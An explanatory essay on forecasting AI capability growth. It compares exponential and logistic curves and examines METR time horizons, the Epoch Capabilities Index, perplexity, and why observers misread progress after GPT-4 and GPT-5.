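# Will AI capability grow faster in the next decade than in the last, and why do forecasters misjudge exponential trends?

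## What would it mean for the next decade to exceed the last?

AI capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks that artificial intelligence systems can do. Good measurements and a good forecast would not quite settle whether it will grow more from 2026 to 2036 than it grew from 2016 to 2026. Two people who agree on every data point, and even on the whole future curve, can still give opposite answers, because "more" has at least three meanings when a quantity compounds, and people switch between them in ordinary speech.

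One of the most discussed measures of AI capability is the time horizon, from the research non-profit METR. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a horizon of four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

### Four kinds of growth

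Linear growth adds the same amount in each equal period, as when someone puts 100 dollars in a drawer every month. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Its equation is dx/dt = r·x, where x is the quantity, t is time and r is the proportional growth rate. The solution is x(t) = x₀·e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r, so it stays the same however large the quantity gets.

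Exponential growth can be slow, though people often use "exponential" to mean "fast". Money at 1% interest grows exponentially and takes about 70 years to double.

A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much of the axis as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears on this scale as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. People who study growth like log plots because a change in the rate shows up as a bend in the line. The same change is hard to see on an ordinary plot, where every exponential curves steeply upward.

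In super-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the line on a log plot curves upward. Suppose a quantity doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on. Those periods add up to 24 months, so on paper the quantity becomes infinite at the end of the second year. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. No physical quantity can become infinite, but one might grow this way for a while. Milder forms of super-exponential growth, such as double exponential growth, keep speeding up but never reach infinity.

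*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's measure, tried several of these shapes on its data. Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. A plain exponential, with only two parameters, accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The paper did not use a double exponential because it had data on just 12 frontier models (the most capable of their time), and a curve with more parameters would probably have fitted the noise.

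That leaves the S-shaped logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised in the 1830s to describe populations that run short of resources. Its equation is dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling. The r·x term is ordinary exponential growth, and the bracket slows that growth as x approaches K. Dividing both sides by x gives the proportional growth rate, r·(1 − x/K), which stays close to r until x is a substantial fraction of K. The quantity grows at 99% of its initial rate at a hundredth of the ceiling, and at 90% at a tenth. At that rate, a doubling that used to take 12 months takes a little over 13. The proportional rate halves only when the quantity reaches half the ceiling.

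The table shows two quantities that start at 1 in 2016 and at first double every year, one with no ceiling and the other with a ceiling of 10,000.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Growth rate under the ceiling, as a share of its initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2021 | 32 | 32 | 99.7% |
| 2026 | 1,024 | 929 | 91% |
| 2031 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 23% |
| 2036 | 1,048,576 | 9,906 | 1% |

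The two differ by about 9% in 2026, which a modest measurement error would hide, but by a factor of more than 100 in 2036.

Armstrong, in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, shows algebraically that over any short stretch of its early part, a logistic curve (a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve) is nearly an exponential with a slightly lower rate. Someone looking for the ceiling therefore has to tell one exponential from another that is a few percent slower. Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found that logistic curves often fit past data impressively but tend to predict later data badly unless the series already runs from before the halfway point to after it. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, reports that a fit to the left side alone may fail completely or return very wide error estimates. Cook also reports that a few points spread along the whole curve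 work better than many points at one end, but forecasters don't yet have data from the far end.

The errors also tend to be in one direction. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field's methods, warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. A fitted plateau just beyond the last data point is therefore weak evidence that a plateau is coming, though it isn't evidence against one either. Kwa and colleagues thought it "essentially impossible" to say when or whether time horizons would level off, because their data showed no sign of it yet.

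### Two meanings of "inflection point"

*Inflection point*, a phrase used constantly in discussions of AI, has two nearly opposite senses. Merriam-Webster defines it first as a turning point, a moment of significant change, and second as the mathematical point where a curve switches from bending upward to bending downward or the reverse. In discussions of technology, the turning point is usually the start of faster progress. Dictionary.com illustrates the term with a technology about to "move forward at a much faster pace". Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Silicon Valley's leaders say the world has entered a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up.

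A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, where annual growth peaks and then starts to decline. An executive who announces that AI has reached its inflection point means that the big gains are starting, but for a statistician describing a logistic curve, the same term means that annual gains have begun to shrink.

An exponential curve bends upward everywhere, so it has no inflection point. The elbow where it seems to turn from flat to steep depends on the range plotted. If a quantity starts at 1 in 2016 and doubles every year, a plot to 2026 on an ordinary scale seems to take off around 2023. If the plot extends to 2036, the apparent take-off moves to about 2033 and the first decade looks flat, because the 2026 value of 1,024 is about a tenth of a percent of the 2036 value. A real take-off, meaning a lasting rise in the growth rate, would appear as an upward bend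 on a log plot.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) applied the mathematical sense to AI in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found its inflection point at 6 June 2025, suggesting that growth might already be past its steepest and could plateau soon. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, which lets the few longest horizons dominate the result, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. They wrote that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and that the data alone cannot rule out either curve. A later reply, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, points to a chart comparing the next model released with the fitted curve, and counts the fit among the famous misidentified sigmoids. The post accepts that every exponential flattens eventually, but denies that the flattening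 has to begin when someone analyses the trend.

AI capability can keep growing after one technique reaches its limit, and Ge and colleagues formalize this in a second model, which treats capability as the product of several logistic curves. They apply it with two curves, one for base language models and one for reasoning, the training that gets a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. They prove that such a product grows exponentially until the first component passes its inflection point, then grows ever more slowly in proportional terms as the others flatten, and levels off after the last. If researchers keep supplying new components, growth continues. Forecasters must then guess whether another advance on the scale of reasoning will arrive, and Ge and colleagues say that curve-fitting cannot settle this.

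### Three readings of "exceed"

On the loosest reading of the question, capability must rise by a greater absolute amount than it did over the last ten years, in whatever unit measures it. On a stricter reading, it must rise by the same factor again, so a thousandfold rise in the first decade must be followed by another thousandfold rise in the second. On the strictest reading, it must grow at a higher rate, which means shorter doubling times and a steeper line on a log plot.

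A quantity that doubles every year grows from 1 in 2016 to 1,024 in 2026 and 1,048,576 in 2036. It gains 1,023 in the first decade and 1,047,552 in the second, which is 1,024 times as much, although the growth rate never changes. The second decade therefore exceeds the first if "exceed" means a larger gain. It only just meets the standard if "exceed" means growing by the same factor again, and doesn't meet it if "exceed" means growing at a higher rate.

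If growth slows to half the old rate, the quantity doubles five times in the second decade and ends at 32,768, a gain still about 31 times the first decade's. The two gains are roughly equal only if growth slows to a tenth of the old rate, so that the quantity doubles once, from 1,024 to 2,048. Even the curve with the ceiling in the table above, which has almost stopped growing by 2036, gains nearly ten times as much after 2026 as before.

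In general, if a quantity grows from 1 to A in the first decade and from A to A·F in the second, the gains are A − 1 and A·(F − 1). When A is large, the second gain is about F − 1 times the first, whatever the exact value of A. The second gain is therefore larger for any F comfortably above 2.

AI capability could therefore gain more in the next decade than in the last even if its growth rate fell considerably, but growing at a higher rate would require acceleration. Someone who expects the coming decade's gain to dwarf the last one's and someone who says progress is slowing may both be right about the same curve.

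Acceleration is a much stronger claim than it sounds, because the growth rate is in the exponent. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's data, describes a change in doubling time from seven months to three and a half as "twice as fast in log space". Over one year, that change means growing about 11-fold instead of about 3-fold. Over a decade, doubling the rate squares the growth factor, so a quantity that would have doubled every year and grown 1,024-fold grows 1,048,576-fold instead.

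The larger-gain reading also has a weakness, because its result depends on the unit. If task length doubles every year, the gain in minutes in the second decade is 1,024 times the gain in the first, but each decade adds exactly ten doublings. Minutes are a natural unit, and for some purposes so are doublings. Nobody has shown that either is the true scale of capability. Nguyen and Fithian looked at how the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks for AI systems rises with the time people need for them, and found the relation nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is also a problem for the same-factor and higher-rate readings, which treat equal factors as equal progress.

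A claim that growth will be faster needs a stated baseline, because a decade's average growth rate can hide a change partway through. Imagine a quantity that doubles every two years from 2016 to 2024 and every six months from 2024 to 2026. It doubles eight times in the decade and grows 256-fold. If it then keeps doubling every six months until 2036, it doubles 20 times and grows about a millionfold. The second decade's growth rate is far above the first's average, even though growth did not accelerate after 2026. A similar change may have happened in AI. Kwa and colleagues noticed in 2025 that the trend for 2024–2025 looked steeper than the trend since 2019, but they had too few models to tell whether this was noise and left the test for a change of slope to later work.

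## How much did AI capability grow from 2016 to 2026?

No measure of capability covers the whole decade. The leading systems of 2016 each did one thing. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that March, could only play Go, so testing it on programming or mathematics would have been uninformative. Today's measures start with language models, which can attempt almost any written question. METR's series begins with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. From 2016 to 2019, the only continuous record is of the computation used for training, which is an input to capability, not a measure of it.

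### How METR obtains a time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian describe how METR sets a length for each of its 228 tasks. Software engineers typically make a total of about four attempts at each task, and a program judges whether each attempt succeeded. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow engineer from dominating the result. For 29% of the tasks, this method didn't produce a valid time, for instance because too few people succeeded, so METR used an expert's figure instead.

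AI systems then attempt the same tasks on their own, about eight times each according to *METR Time Horizons*. How long the AI takes doesn't count. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. With t in minutes, α is the log-odds for a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons at 80% success.

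The gap between the two horizons shows how steep the curve is. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.4. On that curve, the model would succeed at about 95% of two-minute tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. A horizon of nearly five hours therefore doesn't mean that a system can be trusted with every shorter task. The cognitive scientist Marcus's main complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that generative AI's central problem is reliability, and a 50% threshold doesn't test for it.

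The GPT-2 figure in the table comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the last row comes from METR, and the other figures come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Released | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
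| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours |

Going from 2 seconds to 16 hours in about seven years is a 28,800-fold rise, or nearly 15 doublings. Doubling every year would have produced about seven.

The last rows are much less certain than the others. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, almost four doublings. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* repeats that caution about Claude Mythos Preview, which many people on social media had seen as a sign of take-off.

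METR's task suite went from launch to saturation in little more than a year. In March 2025, when METR released its chart, most of the longer tasks were beyond any model. OpenAI's o3, released that spring, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. By May 2026 the chart included Claude Mythos Preview, and the suite, whose longest tasks take people about 30 hours, could no longer set an upper limit on the model's horizon. Marcus replies that the suite is saturated only at a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks would still challenge models at 80% or 95%. Naam's estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* supports Marcus, putting the same model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, well within the suite's range.

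### Many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) wear out just as fast, and few of them span enough difficulty to compare a model from 2020 with one from 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is an attempt to get round this by joining many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. The predicted score is

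score = σ(a·(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and a says how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. One unit more capability raises the score to 73%, and another unit raises it to 88%.

A computer estimates C, D and a together by finding the values that bring predicted scores closest to the real ones. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses the same kind of scale with different numbers, and places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

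Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains that index, scores GPT-3.5 at 118.6, GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1 at 142.3. Its later table puts GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6 in March 2026, a gain of 33 points over GPT-4 in three years. The interval for GPT-4's score runs from 114.6 to 132.7, so the gain could be as small as 26 points or as large as 44.

The method treats capability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues admit it isn't. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Still, one number goes a long way. It predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), and the conversion they found is

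time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 has a capability score (C) of 1.60, which converts to a time horizon of just under 4 minutes. GPT-5 has a C of 2.65, which converts to 3 hours. Both horizons are close to METR's figures. Each extra unit of C multiplies the horizon by about 40, so the steady rise in the ECI and the much steeper rise in the time horizon are largely the same progress measured on different scales.

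### Computation and perplexity

Training computation, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a system, has grown enormously. Researchers can estimate it for both a Go program from 2016 and a chatbot from 2026. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, it would have taken a million times as much computation to train as GPT-2, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. That would have been about 20 doublings in six and a half years, or one every four months.

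OpenAI departed from this pattern with GPT-5. Epoch estimates that it used less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Yet GPT-5 scores about 13 points higher on the ECI. Someone who judged capability by pretraining computation would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI's models got worse in 2025.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported log-perplexity, a measure closer to what pretraining does. It is a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports that it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its recent models. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.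 If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and 0.8 means 45%.

In the years after GPT-4, this series looks very different from METR's. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Most of that gain evidently came after pretraining, especially from reasoning training. One weakness OpenAI lists for perplexity is that reasoning adds a great deal of capability without lowering it at all. Perplexity did fall steeply in 2026.

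After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and Zvi passes on a worry that the graph doesn't correct for this. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, though Zvi doubts it. Comparisons between companies are rare, but Microsoft used the same test text and tokens as OpenAI to get 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model.

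The lowest possible perplexity is also unknown, since no model could predict every token with certainty. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3.

OpenAI says that its models began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics once they reached about 0.76. Other companies made similar claims that autumn. In late November, Zvi reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous of these problems. He added that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

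That report is second-hand. A successful check in Lean is strong evidence that the steps follow, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann Hypothesis and that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't. Until independent mathematicians publicly confirm both, it is safer to treat the proof as a claim. Even if it holds, METR's method can't measure the task, because no human has finished it and there is no human time to record.

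### Tests and real work

Time horizons and the ECI both rely on tasks whose answers a computer or a marking scheme can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to be good evidence about jobs, drawing on METR's own list of how they differ from real work. The tasks are scored automatically, which leaves little room for judgement. They involve no other agents to work or compete with, and they seldom limit resources or punish mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. The difference between passing a test and doing acceptable work can be large. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark.

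Naam finds that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes his allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The time horizons he derives from ECI scores are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Removing the full factor of ten would still leave a threefold or fourfold gap. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, warned that the company's capability index measures easily checked tasks and might overstate the real improvement.

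If the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and at real work were constant, benchmarks would overstate its capability but not its growth rate. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would mean that benchmarks overstate growth too.

### Does capability have a unit?

Nobody has shown that any of these scales has equal steps, so the doubt about whether minutes or doublings are the true unit of capability applies to all of them. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has the same problem. It ranks minerals by which scratches which, and puts topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but the jump in hardness from corundum to diamond is far bigger than the one from topaz to corundum. The order is correct, but the differences between the numbers don't measure differences in hardness. If AI measures are like this, they can show that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4, but they can't show whether progress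 sped up or slowed down.

Steps on the ECI scale are equal only if we assume that benchmark scores follow the function σ. A different S-shaped function might fit the scores nearly as well, but it would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. If each benchmark could have its own function, the scores would determine only the order of the models. Even if σ is right, ratios depend on where Epoch put the zero, which is arbitrary. GPT-5's capability is 1.66 times GPT-4's on the original scale and 1.19 times on the published one, so it makes no sense to ask whether the ECI will grow by the same factor again.

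Minutes do have a true zero, but they probably don't measure capability directly. If they did, AI would have gained as much capability in two months as in all the time before, because Claude Opus 4.6 has about twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released two months earlier. It is more likely that the time people need rises steeply as tasks get harder. A system that improved by equal steps would then show an exponential time horizon, partly because people take so much longer on harder tasks.

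The agreement between the ECI and time horizons may also be weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks. Epoch AI finds that both series steepened in 2024 and presents them as consistent with each other. But the kinds of tests also changed around then. Reasoning models arrived along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, and METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer, multi-step ones.

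Small improvements in per-step accuracy can greatly improve success on long tasks. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. Steady improvement on single steps could therefore look like acceleration on both measures once models moved on to multi-step tests. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the change. Perplexity can't settle the question either, because it doesn't capture the effects of the reasoning training in dispute.

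### The October 2026 reanalysis

Nguyen and Fithian tested one part of this problem on METR's data for 26 AI systems. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian's Model 1 instead fits the curve that best matches the data, provided that longer tasks are never easier and the curve is the same for all systems.

Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty, since two tasks that take people an hour may not be equally hard for a machine. It accounts for the fact that related tasks tend to be hard or easy together, and that repeated runs of one system on one task tend to have the same result. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight runs of one system on one task therefore provide much less information than eight independent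 results would.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their two new models against a version of METR's method by splitting the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting results for each group from the other four. Both new models were more accurate on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, and some of the new estimates for those systems fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. All three methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest systems, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

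Model 2 also gives METR's chart some support. It produces an ability score for each system without converting difficulty into minutes. After a simple rescaling, those scores match the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. So even if minutes are a doubtful label, METR's chart spaces the systems much as a general ability score would. Ho and colleagues' method uses no release dates or data on computation, yet the best models' scores still rise in a roughly straight line over time.

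These replies work well against the objection that the trend is an accident of METR's formula. They work less well against the objection that the results share an artefact, because the ability scores come from the same tasks and also assume a logistic curve. A defender can still argue that the time horizon is useful. People pay for work by the hour, so the length of task that a machine can finish matters whether or not it measures intelligence. That defence requires the conversion between time and difficulty to stay roughly stable. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must for tasks longer than those in the suite, where the curve could turn flat or steep again. If it did, a doubling of the time horizon in 2030 could be a much smaller or much larger advance than a doubling in 2025.

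## Did AI progress stall, or only seem to?

Twice since 2023, many people who follow AI closely decided that progress had stalled, and both times talk of a take-off followed within months. The best scores did flatten for more than a year after GPT-4, but GPT-5 disappointed people even though it was almost exactly on trend. The two episodes therefore don't establish that a lull in progress comes before a speed-up.

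### The fifteen months after GPT-4

GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, in March 2023. By June 2024 the best score was 130.0, a gain of only 4.2 points in fifteen months. The interval around GPT-4's score is wide enough that the true change could be anything from a small loss to a 15-point gain, but the best available estimate supports the view that the frontier moved little.

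Falling prices are another kind of progress, and observers could easily miss them because an index of the best scores does not measure price. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at launch, and $5 for GPT-4o, a model at least as capable, in May 2024.

The flat stretch ended in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, and the best score rose to 136.6. The full o1 reached 142.3 in December. The best score had risen 12.3 points in six months, about three times its gain over the previous fifteen months.

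Talk of AI hitting a wall peaked in November 2024, in the middle of this rise. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that there was no wall.

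The sceptics were largely right about pretraining. OpenAI's perplexity figures, published two years later, show little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But the sceptics mistakenly treated one stage of training as the whole field. Sutskever avoided this mistake, since he also said that everyone was now looking for the next thing to scale.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes the irony that Epoch dates a new, faster trend from early 2024, when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that this faster pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward training behind reasoning models, uses a sizeable share of computing budgets. Gains from reinforcement learning may therefore slow too, as sceptics said gains from pretraining had.

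### The disappointment of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Users soon posted examples of its elementary mistakes, and Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. The component that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model broke on launch day, which gave many people worse answers than they should have received. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o, which some users were fond of, and had to bring it back for paying customers.

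METR first measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, compared this with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, the previous record. At 80% success, the record rose only from 20 minutes to 25. METR later revised its tasks, which is why GPT-5's 50% time horizon is now about three hours.

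Another user in the thread thought the 80% figure was strong evidence against the super-exponential forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid take-off. The forecast predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, and the user didn't expect any model to reach eight times GPT-5's level that year. No model did, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 27 minutes. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, only months later than forecast.

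The thread had good evidence against a very fast forecast, but none of a stall. GPT-5's horizon was 1.49 times that of o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. Growth at that pace doubles the horizon in about six and a half months, slightly faster than METR's long-run trend of seven. METR also judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model in the series, an on-trend improvement. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* said the latest METR results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked".

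Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from comparing it with the models released just before it rather than with GPT-4. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4 on the ECI, over three times the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 in between, so regular users had already seen most of that gain.

### Schrittwieser's argument and his predictions

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked on AlphaGo, described this error in his essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He wrote that people see two consecutive releases, notice little difference in their own conversations, and conclude that AI has reached a plateau. He likened this to the early weeks of Covid-19, when commentators treated a pandemic as a remote possibility even though cases were already growing exponentially.

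The arithmetic supports him. If time horizons double every seven months, two models released two months apart differ by about 22%. That difference is too small to notice in a few conversations, and it is smaller than METR's margins of error. The same arithmetic means that one impressive release can't show that progress is accelerating, which is why Todd wouldn't treat Claude Mythos Preview as proof. Nor does it show that growth will continue. To argue that it will, Schrittwieser extended two trends, one from METR's chart and one from GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compare an AI's work with a professional's across 44 occupations without knowing which is which.

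He predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. His third prediction, which isn't due yet, was that models would often outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

The first prediction came true early by METR's 50% standard. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. That estimate was shaky, partly because METR more often has to guess how long people need for the longest tasks, as Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview's estimate of "at least 16 hours" that spring made the result much more certain. At 80% success, though, the same model reached only four hours, half a working day.

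Real work is a harder test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's researchers' tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate was 13% in March 2026 and 35% in October. Several months after Schrittwieser's deadline, agents were still failing at most of these tasks, though they were improving quickly.

The second prediction has a similar record. In later GDPval results, the top model's work beat or tied with the experts' about 74% of the time. Even allowing for the ties, this is roughly what Schrittwieser predicted. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two top-scoring models on the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one research institute, not "many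 industries", but the result is evidence against taking GDPval to mean that a model could do the job.

METR found a comparable weakness when it added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

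Schrittwieser was therefore right on the measures he chose, when many people expected them to level off. But if "match human experts" means replacing them, the second prediction has not come true yet.

### Why fewer errors are hard to notice

Suppose a task consists of n steps, and an AI system gets each one right with probability p. If a single mistake ruins the task and mistakes are independent, the system succeeds with probability pⁿ. It completes half of all tasks when

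n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, a model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long because it cuts the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

Someone who judges the system by asking it 20 separate questions will have a very different impression.

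| Success per step | Steps in a task completed half the time | Chance of no errors in 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 82% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 90% |
| 99.75% | 277 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 98% |

Most people who try the weakest of these systems see a perfect session, so they can hardly notice that the others are better. On 500-step projects, the weakest finishes fewer than 1 in 100, while the strongest finishes about 6 in 10. This fits what METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found in practice, that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

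Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's data roughly fit a half-life model, in which a system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The system's probability of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% time horizon. Each additional h of task length halves the chance of success, as each half-life halves a quantity of radioactive material.

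Under the model's constant failure rate, the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. That would be 44 minutes for GPT-5 and 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR measured 25 and 27 minutes. Real systems are less reliable on short tasks than the model implies.

One likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, which is the idea behind Nguyen and Fithian's second model. A failure often reflects something the system can't do at all, which more care at each step wouldn't fix. Agents can also notice a mistake and go back to correct it, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies.

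Long tasks may also need different skills. Todd reports a common view that horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially, because a system that can plan and correct itself over several weeks should manage several months too. A reader replied that a junior programmer who can finish a multi-week feature can't necessarily lead a project of a million lines. That seems right to me about programmers, and it is a reason to use the 69-step example to understand why growth can be hard to see, rather than to predict what length of task AI will manage.

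### Easy tests and unreleased models

Many people ask every new model the same few favourite questions. Once a model answers them all well, the next one can't do any better on them, however much stronger it is. Casual users hit this limit first, since models have been able to write recipes and polite emails for years.

A poor reception can still reflect a real fault that benchmarks miss. GPT-6.2 Astra scored very well on benchmarks in November 2026, but Zvi reports mostly negative feedback in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants.

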